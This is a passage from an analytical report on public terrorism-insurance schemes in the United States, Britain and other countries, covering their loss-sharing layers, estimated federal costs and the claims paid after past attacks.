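The 2005 law shifted the most cost to insurers at the start of a claim. The 2007 law kept those terms but raised the recoupment rate from 100 to 133 percent of the amount due and set deadlines for collecting it. The 2015 law raised the rate again, to 140 percent (FindLaw, *An Overview of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*). The 2019 law did little more than extend the program.

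Of all these terms, the retention amount has the most effect on the government's final cost. GAO found that changing it would affect federal exposure more than changing the deductible or the federal share. This is because a higher deductible reduces both what the Treasury pays at first and what it can recoup. In the second case above, the Treasury paid 55 billion dollars towards a 90 billion dollar loss. With a higher deductible it would have paid less, but, leaving aside the extra 40 percent, it would still have ended up 31.3 billion dollars short, which is the total loss minus the retention amount. As long as insurers bear less than the retention amount themselves, the deductible mainly determines how much cash the government has to advance.

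The most the Treasury could lose after compulsory recoupment is the cap minus the retention amount. By this measure, the taxpayer's risk has fallen from 90 billion dollars in 2003 to 72.5 billion in 2007 and 41.3 billion in 2026.

The latest part of the fall happened without a vote in Congress, because the deductible and the retention amount now both grow with premiums. Based on 2020 premiums, all insurers' deductibles together came to 43.8 billion dollars, according to Webel's 2022 overview of the program. Based on 2025 premiums, they came to 65.4 billion, about 50 percent more. The premiums insurers have already reported imply a retention amount of about 62.5 billion for 2027.

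If the premium of the regional insurer in the earlier example had grown as fast as the market's between 2023 and 2025, the insurer would now have 1.12 billion dollars of eligible premium and a deductible of 224 million. It would bear about 320 million of the same 700 million dollar loss, instead of 300 million.

These figures somewhat overstate the burden. Part of the growth in premiums reflects higher building costs and wages, which would also raise the claims from any attack. An insurer whose premiums and claims both rose by 12 percent would bear the same share as before. The burden has grown only to the extent that premiums have outpaced the losses an attack would cause, and nobody can measure that closely.

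The total of all deductibles is also an upper limit on the losses needed to trigger federal payments, which would probably start far below it. Webel told the House subcommittee that an attack could hardly affect every insurer, since many small ones cover separate parts of the country. A bomb in one city might use up the deductibles of a dozen companies and leave hundreds of others with no claims. The Congressional Research Service still warns that if the trend continues, the program could end up sharing very little terrorism risk.

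### Pool Re's layers

Britain's scheme has no per-claim formula like the American one. Pool Re's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–2026* (2026) sets out the layers as they stood on 31 March 2026. The table shows how they would divide two hypothetical losses, in billions of pounds, assuming that both are large enough to use up every member's retention.

| Layer, starting with the first to pay | Size | Loss of 5 billion | Loss of 15 billion |
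|---|---|---|---|
| Member insurers' retentions | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Pool Re's fund, primary part | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Catastrophe bond | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Retrocession | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Pool Re's fund, excess part | 6.99 | 1.25 | 6.99 |
| Premiums paid to the Treasury | 2.37 | 0 | 2.37 |
| Treasury loan | No limit | 0 | 1.89 |

The layers before the loan total about 13.1 billion pounds. A catastrophe bond is a way to buy reinsurance from investors, who put up their money at the start and earn interest on it, but lose some or all of it if an attack causes losses large enough to reach their layer.

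Pool Re's fund appears twice because Pool Re's private protection sits between the two layers of loss that the fund pays. The fund pays for fairly small losses. The bond investors and private reinsurers start paying only when the total nears 1 billion pounds, and they bear most of a medium-sized loss. The fund takes over again for a large one. In the 5 billion pound case, private insurers, investors and reinsurers pay 3.3 billion. The fund pays 1.7 billion and still has more than 5.7 billion left for another attack.

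In the 15 billion pound case, public money would be needed once losses passed about 10.7 billion pounds. Pool Re's account of its resources can mislead because it counts all 13.1 billion pounds as protecting the taxpayer, including 2.37 billion of premium it has already paid to the Treasury for the guarantee. The Treasury holds this sum to Pool Re's credit and would have to pay it back after a large enough attack.

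The last layer is a loan that Pool Re would have to repay, presumably from later premiums. Those premiums come from insurers that sell terrorism cover and, through them, from the customers who buy it. Repayment would fall on fewer businesses than an American surcharge would, and could take much longer.

Members' retentions, the first layer, totalled 275 million pounds until April 2025, when Pool Re changed the reinsurance it sells. Members used to reinsure terrorism risk policy by policy. Each member now buys a yearly contract that covers its whole portfolio once its losses for the year exceed its retention. Retentions rose to 452 million pounds under the new contract and to 536 million when members renewed it in April 2026. Pool Re also issued another 100 million pound catastrophe bond that month. If the other layers stayed the same, the fund would now pay about 1.5 billion of a 5 billion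 pound loss instead of 1.7 billion.

Still, British insurers keep far less of the risk than American insurers do. Even after the April 2026 renewal, their combined retentions are about 11 percent of a 5 billion pound loss. Suppose a 5 billion dollar loss in the United States fell equally on ten insurers, each with 5 billion dollars of eligible premium. Each would lose 500 million dollars, half its deductible, so the Treasury would pay nothing. American deductibles total around a hundred times British retentions, a far larger gap than the difference in size between the two economies.

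### France, Germany and Australia

The French pool, GAREAT, is broadly similar to Pool Re. For large commercial risks, its member insurers share the first layer of the year's losses and private reinsurers cover the next. The Caisse Centrale de Réassurance, a state-owned reinsurer, covers losses above that with no upper limit, because the French state guarantees its cover. GAREAT relies on passing the risk on each year, whereas Pool Re has built up a fund of several billion.

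Germany, like the United States, limits how much the government could have to pay. Extremus and its private reinsurers pay roughly the first 2.5 billion euros of losses in a year. The federal guarantee then covers a layer more than twice as large, and Extremus has no protection beyond that. Large policyholders therefore bear the risk of an attack whose losses exceed both layers.

In Australia, each insurer first pays its own losses up to a retention that depends on its premium. The Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation (ARPC) then pays from its own fund and from more than 3 billion Australian dollars of retrocession. The state guarantee of up to 10 billion comes last. If the bill looks likely to exceed the guarantee, the minister must set a reduction percentage when declaring the incident, and insurers then cut the claims that the scheme covers by that percentage. With a reduction of 20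 percent, a shopkeeper with a valid claim for 1 million dollars would receive 800,000.

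## Reconstructing what losses were expected

The American formula can divide any loss between insurers and the government, but it doesn't predict how large losses will be. Insurers usually estimate future losses from past claims, but TRIA has produced none. Estimating the expected losses Congress took on in 2002, or would take on by renewing the program now, therefore requires another method.

Analysts have estimated terrorism losses in three ways. Some describe a single attack and work out its cost. Others model thousands of possible attacks and their probabilities. Budget offices estimate what a bill would cost the government over a set number of years.

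### What a legislator can learn from each

For the invented insurer with 1,000 buildings in one city, an analyst with a single scenario might report that the truck bomb would cost 100 million dollars, of which the state would pay 50 million. A legislator could use this to check whether the insurer would survive and whether the state's promise was large enough. But because the scenario has no probability attached, nobody could work out what the promise was worth.

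A probabilistic model supplies the probabilities needed to calculate the average annual loss and the loss for each return period. Legislators could then judge whether a premium was high enough. But these estimates are only as reliable as the probabilities, which for terrorism come mostly from expert opinion.

A budget analyst would take the state's 0.5 million dollar share of the average, subtract what the state expected to recover afterwards, and add up the results over a fixed period, usually ten years in the United States. Legislators can compare the total with the cost of a road or a tax cut, but it is a poor guide to the cost in any single year.

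The three methods also depend on one another. Budget analysts take their average loss from the insurance industry's models, and modelers build those models from scenarios. Agreement among the three would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement among independent methods.

### Truck bombs and NBCR attacks

Early studies of TRIA relied heavily on single scenarios. *TRIA and Beyond* (2005), from the Wharton School's risk center, simulated truck bombs at large office buildings and applied TRIA's rules to see how insurers, policyholders and taxpayers would share the resulting losses.

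This approach lets an analyst apply two versions of the law to the same attack, so a legislator can see what the change does without knowing how likely the attack is. In an invented example, an attack costs 25 billion dollars, of which insurers bear 12 billion and the Treasury pays 13 billion. On the 2005 terms, with a retention amount of 15 billion, the Treasury would have had to recoup only 3 billion of its payment. On the 2006 terms, with a retention amount of 25 billion, it would have had to recoup all 13 billion.

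In 2006 the American Academy of Actuaries estimated much larger losses. A truck bomb in New York could cost insurers about $12 billion, and a large NBCR attack there about $778 billion, well over half of it in workers' compensation. Even in Des Moines, Iowa, a large NBCR attack could cost about $42 billion, more than three times the estimate for the New York truck bomb. TRIA does not cover some of these losses, such as life insurance.

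Later estimates are of similar size. The Federal Insurance Office cites an estimate by the catastrophe-modeling firm RMS that losses from NBCR attacks could reach $625 billion. Both totals are far above TRIA's cap, so under current law policyholders would bear most of such a loss.

Insurers have also used scenarios to decide whether to take on a risk at all. In early 2004, a group of 14 insurers considered sharing their workers' compensation losses from terrorism, including NBCR attacks, in a private pool. *Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (Torregrosa 2005), a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) paper, reports that projections showed the pool could handle an attack the size of the one on the World Trade Center but not the worst NBCR cases. The insurers dropped the plan, mainly because they feared that a catastrophic attack could exhaust the capital behind workers' compensation insurance even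 with a pool.

### Newark and Ashburn

Since 2017, the Treasury has asked insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. It specifies the location, the number of dead and injured, and the extent of the property damage. Insurers then calculate what they would owe on their policies in force and how that amount would be divided under TRIA. The 2025 scenario was an attack in Newark, New Jersey, and the 2026 scenario was a physical and cyber attack on data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, that disrupted the cloud services running on them.

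The table adds up the answers from every category of insurer the Treasury asked. The last row applies the 140 percent recoupment rate to the federal payment.

| Millions of dollars | Newark | Ashburn |
|---|---|---|
| Insured loss | 1,517 | 14,580 |
| Insurers pay | 925 | 5,632 |
| Private reinsurers pay | 310 | 4,101 |
| Treasury pays | 281 | 4,846 |
| Surcharges on policyholders | 394 | 6,785 |

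The Treasury would get all its money back in both cases, because the losses are far below the industry retention amount.

According to the Newark answers, captives would receive 276 million of the 281 million dollars the Treasury would pay. That would cover about two-thirds of the 408 million in losses they reported. The large commercial insurers reported 560 million in losses and would get nothing, since none of them exceeded its deductible. Commercial policyholders across the country would then pay 394 million dollars in surcharges, nearly all of it because of payments to other companies' captives.

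Ashburn did not follow that pattern. The attack's physical losses (property damage and worker injuries) came to $1.59 billion, almost the same as Newark's. Yet the Treasury would pay $394 million, compared with $281 million for Newark, and only $7 million would go to captives. The federal cost depends heavily on which insurers cover the buildings, so a legislator can't work it out from the size of the loss alone.

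Cyber losses make up 12.9 billion dollars of the Ashburn total, or about 88 percent. Captives and foreign insurers that specialize in hard-to-place American risks, many of them syndicates at Lloyd's, account for nearly three-quarters of the cyber loss. The Treasury would pay 4.4 billion dollars of it, which would be most of the program's payments in this scenario.

The Treasury did not question small insurers for these figures. It also excluded liability claims, which made up about 12 percent of the losses from September 11, because insurers could not reasonably predict whom the victims would sue. Neither scenario has a probability, so the $4.8 billion figure for Ashburn is the loss from a single event and can't be used in a budget.

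### How much money a pool needs

Unlike the US program, a pool needs managers to decide in advance how much money is enough. The size of its fund may not be a forecast of the losses they expect.

Pool Re's expected losses can't be inferred from the size of its fund. Its original rules set only one target, a fund of £1 billion, which determined when Pool Re had to start paying the Treasury. The present fund is what remains of more than thirty years of premiums and investment returns after claims and other costs. If the IRA had kept bombing London, the fund would probably be smaller, although expected losses would be higher.

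Pools use scenarios to test whether their money would cover a particular attack. Pool Re has worked with Cranfield University on modeling terrorist attacks, and ARPC with Geoscience Australia, a government science agency, on how explosions and toxic plumes would spread through city centers. Engineers can calculate the damage from a given bomb in a given place much better than anyone can estimate the chance of the attack. ARPC could use such modeling to estimate whether a bomb in central Sydney would exhaust its fund and its retrocession, but not how often to expect one. Australia's 10 billion dollar guarantee is not a measure of expected losses either, because it is the most the government has promised to pay, which can be far larger or smaller than the expected loss.

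### Ten thousand simulated cyberattacks

The Federal Insurance Office has estimated probabilities for losses from cyberattacks. It used a type of commercial modeling tool that simulates how often attacks happen and what they cost. It ran the tool on artificial portfolios rather than real policies. The portfolios matched the premiums, coverage limits and customer sizes that insurers had reported, and the office filled in the other details from the tool's database. The largest portfolio represented 61 insurers with 2.05 million policies and $1.84 trillion of coverage, about 95 percent of the cyber coverage reported by domestic insurers other than captives.

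The office then ran three kinds of attack, each on a different portfolio and each 10,000 times:

- **Ransomware at an email provider.** Attackers break into a leading email service, encrypt selected customers' data and demand payment.
- **Mass revocation of certificates.** Attackers break into a company that issues digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity to each other, and cancel a huge number of them. Websites stop working, and employees cannot log in remotely.
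- **A ransomware worm.** Malicious software spreads by itself through a flaw in an operating system, encrypting hard drives and demanding payment.

If each run stands for one year and the 10,000 years are ranked from worst to best, the hundredth-worst year gives the 1-in-100-year loss and the tenth-worst gives the 1-in-1,000-year loss. The next table gives the shortest and longest return periods at which the office reported a loss for each attack.

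| Attack | Portfolio | Average annual loss | Shortest return period with a loss | 1-in-1,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email ransomware | 23 small insurers | $20.5 million | $51.6 million at 1 in 20 years | More than $1.7 billion |
| Certificate revocation | 13 larger insurers | $117.8 million | $1.6 billion at 1 in 50 years | $13.9 billion |
| Ransomware worm | 61 insurers of all sizes | $238.9 million | $3.29 billion at 1 in 100 years | $49.21 billion |

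The worm causes no losses even in a 1-in-50 year, so its average annual loss of $238.9 million comes entirely from rarer events. Years at least as bad as the 1-in-1,000 loss contribute at least $49 million of that average (0.001 × $49.21 billion), or about a fifth. Only ten of the 10,000 simulated years are that bad. More runs would make the estimate more stable, but they wouldn't improve the assumptions about how often such worms appear.

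The one real case for comparison is the WannaCry worm of 2017, which reached about 300,000 computers in 150 countries and caused an estimated $4 billion of economic loss, of which insurers paid $60 million. The model's 1-in-100-year worm would cost insurers more than fifty times what WannaCry cost them. That may be reasonable, since many more businesses have cyber insurance now, but one event is not enough to tell.

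Two assumptions matter more than the arithmetic. The office assumed that the Treasury Secretary would certify the attack, and it applied none of the exclusions an insurer might use to refuse a claim. The first assumption is a strong one. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* reports that GAO concluded in 2025 that cyberterrorism may not readily meet TRIA's certification criteria. A worm that demands ransom looks like ordinary crime unless investigators can show that its creators wanted to coerce the public or the government.

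If only one such worm in ten met the test, a certified loss of 3.29 billion dollars would occur about once in 1,000 years instead of once in 100, and the average annual loss from certified worms would fall to about 24 million dollars. Exclusions would reduce that average further. But the portfolios leave out captives and foreign insurers, the two groups that reported most of the cyber loss in the Ashburn scenario, so actual losses could exceed the modeled ones.

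The results also do not estimate federal cost. Losses from the email attack would reach the program trigger of 200 million dollars somewhere between the 1-in-20 and 1-in-50-year loss, and losses from the worm would reach it between the 1-in-50 and 1-in-100-year loss. But the insurers with the most cyber business also tend to have the largest deductibles, some above 1 billion dollars, and the office concluded that these insurers might receive nothing from the program.

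### The Congressional Budget Office's estimates

Torregrosa notes that CBO did not estimate the cost of the 2002 act. CBO had estimated the cost of an earlier House bill in November 2001, and the House Ways and Means Committee's *Terrorism Risk Protection Act* (2001) includes that estimate, but Congress passed a law with different terms. Congress therefore accepted a risk of up to 90 billion dollars a year without an official estimate of the average cost.

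CBO has estimated the cost of later renewals. It explains its method most fully in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2014* (2014), on a Senate bill to extend the program for seven years.

CBO began with the models insurers used to set terrorism premiums. Insurers already had these models because state regulators generally expect premiums to rest on a widely accepted one. Many of the numbers in the models were expert estimates, informed in part by failed plots. After allowing for customers who decline terrorism cover, CBO estimated that losses covered by TRIA would average about $2.1 billion a year, including $650 million from nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks.

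The average loss of $650 million a year could come from one $65 billion attack every century or one $650 billion attack every thousand years. Insurers might survive the smaller attack, but they would need the cap to survive the larger one.

Next, CBO applied the loss-sharing terms. It removed losses above the cap and those below the trigger, which was 100 million dollars at the time. It considered both attacks that hit a few insurers with small deductibles and attacks that hit several with large ones. It then calculated the federal share of the remaining losses, which came to about 570 million dollars a year, or 4.0 billion dollars over the seven years. That was roughly 27 percent of the expected insured loss.

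Finally, it accounted for the years insurers take to settle claims after a catastrophe. It projected about 3.5 billion dollars of federal spending in the ten years to 2024 and 460 million later, while surcharges would bring in 4.0 billion within the ten years. The bill was therefore projected to reduce the deficit by 460 million dollars over the decade and have no net effect over its whole life, even though it exposed the government to terrorism losses.

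The sums came out even because the bill set the surcharge rate at 135.5 percent. CBO expected 5.4 billion dollars of surcharges, but it treats a surcharge as a tax and assumes that such a tax reduces income and payroll tax receipts by about a quarter. Since 1.355 × 0.74 is almost exactly 1, the extra 35.5 percent only replaced the lost revenue. CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk*, an analysis from early 2015, estimated that a later version of the bill would have had a net cost of about 900 million dollars at a rate of 100 percent.

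The same figures imply that very large attacks contributed little to CBO's estimate. Without the extra 35.5 percent, the 5.4 billion dollars of surcharges would be just under 4.0 billion, which is also the total federal spending that CBO expected. Since CBO assumed that the Secretary would not use the discretion to recoup more than the law required, almost all the expected cost must have come from attacks small enough for compulsory recoupment to cover. CBO did assume that attacks on the scale of September 11 would happen "very rarely, if at all". A legislator who read that the bill had no net cost would have learned very little about the attacks that could leave taxpayers with tens of billions of dollars to pay.

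The table collects the estimates. Net cost means spending minus surcharges, so a negative figure is a gain to the budget.

| Date | What CBO estimated | Expected federal spending | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2004 | Two-year extension, not enacted | $1.3 billion over ten years | About $0.8 billion |
| January 2005 | The original program, in its last year | $0.63 billion to 2015 | About $0.3 billion |
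| 2005 | Two-year extension, enacted | $1.5 billion over ten years | Unclear |
| September 2007 | A broader House bill | $10.4 billion to 2017, then $13.7 billion | $8.4 billion to 2017 |
| 2007 | Seven-year extension, enacted | $7.7 billion in total | About $1 billion |
| June 2014 | Seven-year Senate bill | $4.0 billion in total | Zero |
| December 2014 | Six-year House version | $3.3 billion in total | −$0.12 billion |

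The 2005 figure comes from Insurance Journal (2006), which calls it a "government cost" without saying whether it allows for surcharges. The figure for the 2007 House bill comes from the Consumer Federation of America's *CBO Estimate Finds Terrorism Insurance Expansion Would Cost Taxpayers Tens of Billions* (2007), a press release by a campaign group that wanted Congress to cut the program back. It is not the cost of the law Congress passed that year. The December 2014 version had the financial terms that became law in January 2015.

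The expected cost per year of cover roughly halved between the 2007 law and the 2014 Senate bill, from 1.1 billion dollars to 570 million. CBO says its estimates of terrorism losses had fallen since 2007, in line with those of some commercial modelers. The program's terms had also become stricter. In 2004, CBO expected an average annual loss of 1.5 billion dollars and calculated that the government would need to charge almost 700 million a year to break even, nearly half the expected loss. Ten years later, the share was about a quarter. The comparison is rough, because in 2004 the program covered only attacks with a foreign link.

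The 2004 estimate also shows some of the probabilities behind it, which is rare. CBO put the chance of a year with no covered attack at close to 50 percent, so it thought an attack slightly more likely than not. But it also wrote that it had no basis for estimating the likelihood of attacks in any single year. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the 50 percent came from the insurers' models and CBO was passing it on.

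The estimates also depend heavily on accounting rules. CBO's figures include no charge for the risk that taxpayers bear, so they are probably lower than what a private reinsurer would charge for the same cover. The President's budget left out expected claims because they were so uncertain, and showed only the cost of running the program. CBO estimated that cost at $14 million for 2003 to 2005.

CBO's cost estimates also depend on the ten-year period they cover. In early 2015, CBO considered a version of the bill that allowed ten years after each attack to collect surcharges, instead of requiring all of the money by 2024. The change raised the estimated cost within the decade by about $1 billion but left the cost over all years roughly the same. The 2024 deadline fell at the end of the ten-year period, which kept the bill's estimated cost for that period as low as possible. The 2026 bills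 would set their last deadline at September 2036, again ten years ahead.

The evidence for the 2019 renewal is thin. The Congressional Record (2019) for 18 November shows that the House received a cost estimate before it voted on the bill, H.R. 4634 (the unsuccessful 2004 bill had the same number). *All bills that have been scored by the CBO*, a list on the Spending Tracker website, gives a figure of $4.4 billion but does not indicate whether that is before or after surcharges. The list also describes a program running through 2030, three years past the end date Congress enacted, so the figure may belong to an earlier draft.

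In 2026 the House Financial Services Committee approved its bill before it had any estimate. In January, John Rose, a Tennessee Republican, proposed an amendment to cut the federal share to 70 percent, raise the trigger to 250 million dollars and study an annual fee for insurers. The committee rejected the amendment 49 to 2 and approved the bill 51 to 2. According to its report, which the U.S. House of Representatives published in March, the committee had asked CBO for an estimate but had not received it. The committee promised to adopt CBO's figure once it arrived.

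## Counting what the schemes have paid

Most terrorism schemes have paid little or nothing. Pool Re has paid £634 million, nearly all of it for bombings in its first four years. South Africa and Israel have paid out far more, using public money, but for riots and war rather than terrorism alone.

### The United States

The US federal government reimbursed no insurer under its program from 2002 to the end of September 2026, when Hemenway reported on the Senate vote. The program does have staff and running costs, which is presumably why the insurers' trade association that Hemenway quotes says it has operated at "virtually" no cost to taxpayers.

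Private insurers have paid claims for attacks that the Treasury never certified, but the Treasury publishes no running total of these claims, and the available figures are incomplete. In Boston, where the property and casualty loss was too small to certify, property and casualty insurers faced claims of roughly $2 million, while health insurers faced more than $20 million.

The insured loss from the San Bernardino attack is harder to estimate. On 2 December 2015 a county health inspector, Syed Rizwan Farook, and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, shot 14 people dead and wounded more than 20 at an event for county staff in California. The FBI investigated it as terrorism. The building suffered little damage and most of the victims were county employees at work, so the main cost was workers' compensation, which the county largely self-insured. TRIA counts only insurers' losses, so payments from an employer's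 own budget don't count toward certification.

California's death benefit gives a rough idea of the sums. At the time, a worker's family with three or more dependants was entitled to $320,000. If all 14 families had received that amount, the total would have been about $4.5 million, below TRIA's certification minimum. Medical care for the wounded and continuing payments to young children would have added to that total. Few figures for the final bill have been published, so San Bernardino is best recorded as an insured loss of unknown but modest size.

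Much larger private payments followed two attacks that did not meet the purpose test. Insurers paid $751 million of the Las Vegas settlement. On Christmas Day 2020, Anthony Warner blew up a camper van in the centre of Nashville, killing himself and damaging more than 40 buildings. The property damage almost certainly exceeded $5 million, but the FBI concluded that Warner had wanted to end his life and had not tried to coerce anyone. Insurers treated the blast as an ordinary explosion.

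The claims record also leaves out what the government pays for its own property. In the autumn of 2001, a year before TRIA, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people. Cleaning a Senate office building and a postal facility in Washington cost more than $1 billion, according to WTW's survey, and the postal facility stayed shut for two years. No insurance scheme would have recorded that spending. The private owner of the building that housed the National Enquirer sold it for $40,000 rather than pay to clean it.

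### Britain: a few large bombs

Pool Re's total has barely changed in nearly a decade. In a June 2017 presentation to an advisory committee of the US Treasury, the company reported that it had paid £635 million for 13 events (Pool Re, 2017). Its latest accounts give £634 million for 13 events up to March 2026. The difference may be rounding or a small adjustment. The British Treasury has paid none of this total under its guarantee, which does not extend to Northern Ireland.

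Pool Re's largest payment was £262 million for the Bishopsgate bomb of April 1993, which is 41 percent of its total. Eight claims from 1993 to 1996, including Bishopsgate, make up 95 percent, or about £603 million. The remaining five events cost about £32 million together. Even if all of that came after 1996, Pool Re has paid an average of little more than £1 million a year since then.

There is no published breakdown of the £341 million, but most of it must have gone on claims from two IRA bombs in 1996, one at South Quay in London's Docklands in February and one in the centre of Manchester in June. The Independent reported cost estimates of about £170 million for Docklands and £411 million for Manchester. On those estimates, which total £581 million, at least £240 million fell on someone other than Pool Re, such as insurers paying their own share or owners without cover. The newspaper also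 reported that up to a third of the firms hit in Manchester were thought to have received limited compensation because they lacked terrorism insurance.

The table lists the certified attacks and what is known of their cost. The attacks are taken from a timeline in Pool Re's *Annual Report 2022–23* (2023), except for the synagogue fire of 2026, which has been added.

| Year | Certified attacks | Cost |
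|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Bishopsgate; Bournemouth | Pool Re paid £262 million for Bishopsgate |
| 1994 | West End; Marble Arch; Israeli embassy; Israeli charity in Finchley; Bognor Regis | Probably a small part of the £341 million |
| 1996 | South Quay; Manchester | Probably most of the £341 million |
| 2001 | Wood Lane; Ealing Broadway | Part of the £32 million |
| 2005 | London Underground | Part of the £32 million |
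| 2013 | Portishead | Part of the £32 million |
| 2017 | Westminster; Manchester Arena; Borough Market | Too little to change the total |
| 2019 | London Bridge | Nothing from Pool Re |
| 2026 | Machzike Hadath Synagogue | Nothing from Pool Re by 31 March |

The timeline lists 17 attacks, and the synagogue attack brings the total to 18, so the 13 events that Pool Re cites are too few to be a count of the Treasury's certificates. Thirteen of the attacks happened before 2017, which suggests that Pool Re is counting events that led to payments of any size. City AM counts 17 events and reports that the last payout followed the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017. If so, that payout was too small to change a total rounded to the nearest million.

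City AM also puts the payments at more than £1.25 billion, twice the official figure of £635 million. The higher number appears in Pool Re's *Annual Report 2019* (2022), which adjusts the £635 million for inflation. Pool Re (2025) raised the adjusted figure to £1.68 billion, in March 2025 prices. The £430 million increase is entirely due to inflation, because Pool Re paid no significant claims in the intervening years.

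Adjusting for inflation also understates what a repeat of the Bishopsgate bombing would cost, because the City of London has taller and more expensive buildings than in 1993. Pool Re told the committee in 2017 that the same bomb would now cost it more than £1 billion, about four times what it had paid.

### How first estimates went wrong

Some early estimates of the cost of the Bishopsgate bomb were too high and others too low. Within days of the bombing, British insurers dismissed an estimate of £1 billion and put the cost at £300 million to £400 million. On that basis, The Independent forecast that the bomb would exhaust the new pool and leave the government to pay in full for any further IRA bombing in Britain that year.

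A year later the estimate had risen again, and Durman (1994), in *Pool Re shows pounds 140m City bomb shortfall*, reported a total insured cost of about £700 million. Pool Re expected to pay £360 million of it. Other insurers had to cover nearly half. Some of them had no reinsurance, while others still had contracts with private reinsurers from before the market collapsed. Pool Re eventually paid £262 million, £98 million less than it had expected. Insurers set money aside before they have examined every claim, and they often settle claims for less than they set aside.

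| When | Figure for Bishopsgate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | £1 billion | Early estimate, which insurers rejected |
| April 1993 | £300 million to £400 million | Insurers' own estimate of the cost |
| April 1994 | About £700 million | Total insured cost |
| April 1994 | £360 million | Claims Pool Re expected to pay |
| June 2017 | £262 million | Claims Pool Re had paid |

Pool Re got through its first year without government money because claims take time to settle. It had collected £222 million in premiums and owed £360 million, a shortfall of nearly £140 million, but it had paid out only £47.6 million by the end of 1993. The company secretary, Keith Loney, said that it would turn to the government only if it ran out of money, and later years' premiums arrived before the remaining claims had to be paid. Pool Re has never called on the government guarantee, but nothing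 on the scale of Bishopsgate happened in 1994 or 1995. Another such bomb in either year could well have used up the fund and forced Pool Re to call on the guarantee.

The 2017 attacks led to many claim notifications but almost no payments. In June, Pool Re had five active claim notifications from the Westminster attack and "many more" from Manchester. In July, its chief executive, Julian Enoizi, told Insurance Journal that Westminster, Manchester and London Bridge had all produced claims and that more were still arriving. He expected the largest claims to come from damage to the Manchester concert hall and the closure of the railway station beside it.

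Pool Re's *Annual Report 2017* (2022) recorded one new claim for the year, with £5,000 outstanding in December for a loss adjuster's fees. Pool Re's *Annual Report 2018* (2022) recorded no new claims and nothing outstanding.

The drop had two causes. The Westminster notifications were for income lost without physical damage, which Pool Re could not then reinsure. Members together also had to bear the first £150 million of losses from any one event, so a damaged concert hall could easily cost insurers money without costing Pool Re any.

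Some businesses received nothing from either. More than 150 small firms around Borough Market together lost at least £1.5 million during the closure, or about £10,000 each. Claims for deaths and injuries from the vehicle attacks fell under motor insurance. Enoizi pointed out that British motor insurance provides unlimited cover, so the insurer of a hired van could be liable for the people a terrorist runs over.

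Pool Re paid no claims for three attacks in Britain between March 2019 and the end of that year, one of which killed two people at Fishmongers' Hall, beside London Bridge. In the year to March 2026, a member insurer reported a claim from an event that the Treasury then certified, presumably the synagogue fire. The claim was too small for Pool Re to pay any of it, but it counted towards the insurer's retention for the year, so a second attack that year would have cost the insurer less before Pool Re began to pay.

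Since 2016 Pool Re has paid its members £597 million in dividends, nearly as much as it has paid in claims since 1993.

### Spain: steady payments from a public body

Spain has the longest record of terrorism claims in continental Europe. The Basque separatist group ETA bombed and shot people for four decades, and the Consorcio paid for insured damage throughout. It collects a surcharge on most property, motor and accident policies, and policyholders claim from it directly.

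The Consorcio's best-known terrorism claims came from two attacks in Madrid. On 11 March 2004 Islamist terrorists set off ten bombs on four commuter trains and killed more than 190 people. Much of the loss was death and injury, which the Consorcio covers if the victim had an accident policy that carried the surcharge. On 30 December 2006 ETA blew up a van in a car park at Barajas airport. The bomb killed two men and brought down much of the building, with more than a thousand cars inside or nearby. Most of that loss was property damage, and car owners could claim from the Consorcio through their policies.

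Each attack appears to have cost the Consorcio tens of millions of euros. It paid from its own reserves and did not need the state's guarantee. Policyholders' surcharges had already funded those reserves, so the summary table below lists the money as the scheme's own.

The Spanish state also compensates victims of terrorism directly from its budget, whether or not they had insurance. These payments do not appear in the Consorcio's claims.

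The Consorcio's main business is floods, so treating all its payouts as terrorism losses would greatly overstate the cost of terrorism. The floods around Valencia in October 2024 cost it several billion euros, perhaps a hundred times what it paid for either of the Madrid attacks.

### France, Germany, the Netherlands and Australia

France had some of the worst terrorist attacks in Europe in 2015 and 2016, and its pool, GAREAT, paid nothing for them. Gunmen killed 130 people in Paris on 13 November 2015, and a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice on 14 July 2016 and killed 86. Pool Re told the American committee that three major attacks had resulted in no payment from GAREAT, and that business interruption losses after the Paris attacks could reach $12 billion although the property damage was negligible. That estimate deserves caution because Pool Re gave no working for it and was campaigning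 at the time for the legal power to reinsure this kind of loss.

Another French fund, the FGTI, compensated people injured in the attacks and the families of the dead. It is funded by a flat levy on property insurance contracts, which the government raised from €3.30 to €4.30 a contract in 2016 and to €5.90 in 2017. Nearly every insured household and business pays the levy, so the French public bore a cost from the attacks, but none of it went through the terrorism pool. The levy can't be used to measure terrorism losses, because the FGTI also compensates victims of ordinary violent crime.

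Extremus, the German insurer, has had no claim large enough to attract public notice, and nothing suggests that the federal guarantee has ever paid. Extremus's policies were a poor match for the deadliest Islamist attack in Germany, in December 2016, when Anis Amri drove a stolen lorry into a Berlin Christmas market and killed 12 people. The damage to the stalls was small compared with the injuries, and the injured turned to public aid and to a fund that German motor insurers run for victims of road traffic.

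The Dutch scheme, NHT, is a pool of insurers with a limit of €1 billion a year. It has faced no large attack since it began in 2003, and there is no report of a substantial payment.

Australia's scheme has recorded claims from one event, the Lindt café siege of 2014. After the government declared it a terrorist incident, businesses in central Sydney claimed about 2 million Australian dollars. Each insurer's share was below its retention, so ARPC paid nothing. The claims figure dates from before the Bondi Beach shooting of December 2025, in which 15 people died.

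In recent years ARPC has paid out much more for cyclones than for terrorism. The Australian government added a cyclone pool to ARPC's duties in 2022, and WTW's survey describes a wider move by state-backed pools into weather losses that insurers no longer want to cover. Anyone using ARPC's accounts to draw conclusions about terrorism has to separate the two kinds of payment first.

In India, by contrast, attackers did cause heavy damage to insured buildings. Ten gunmen attacked Mumbai in November 2008, and fires and grenades wrecked parts of the Taj Mahal Palace and Oberoi hotels. The country's terrorism pool had no government guarantee, and it covered claims of several billion rupees, its largest loss, without public money. A pool can evidently handle a loss of that size by itself.

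### South Africa: a pool that ran out

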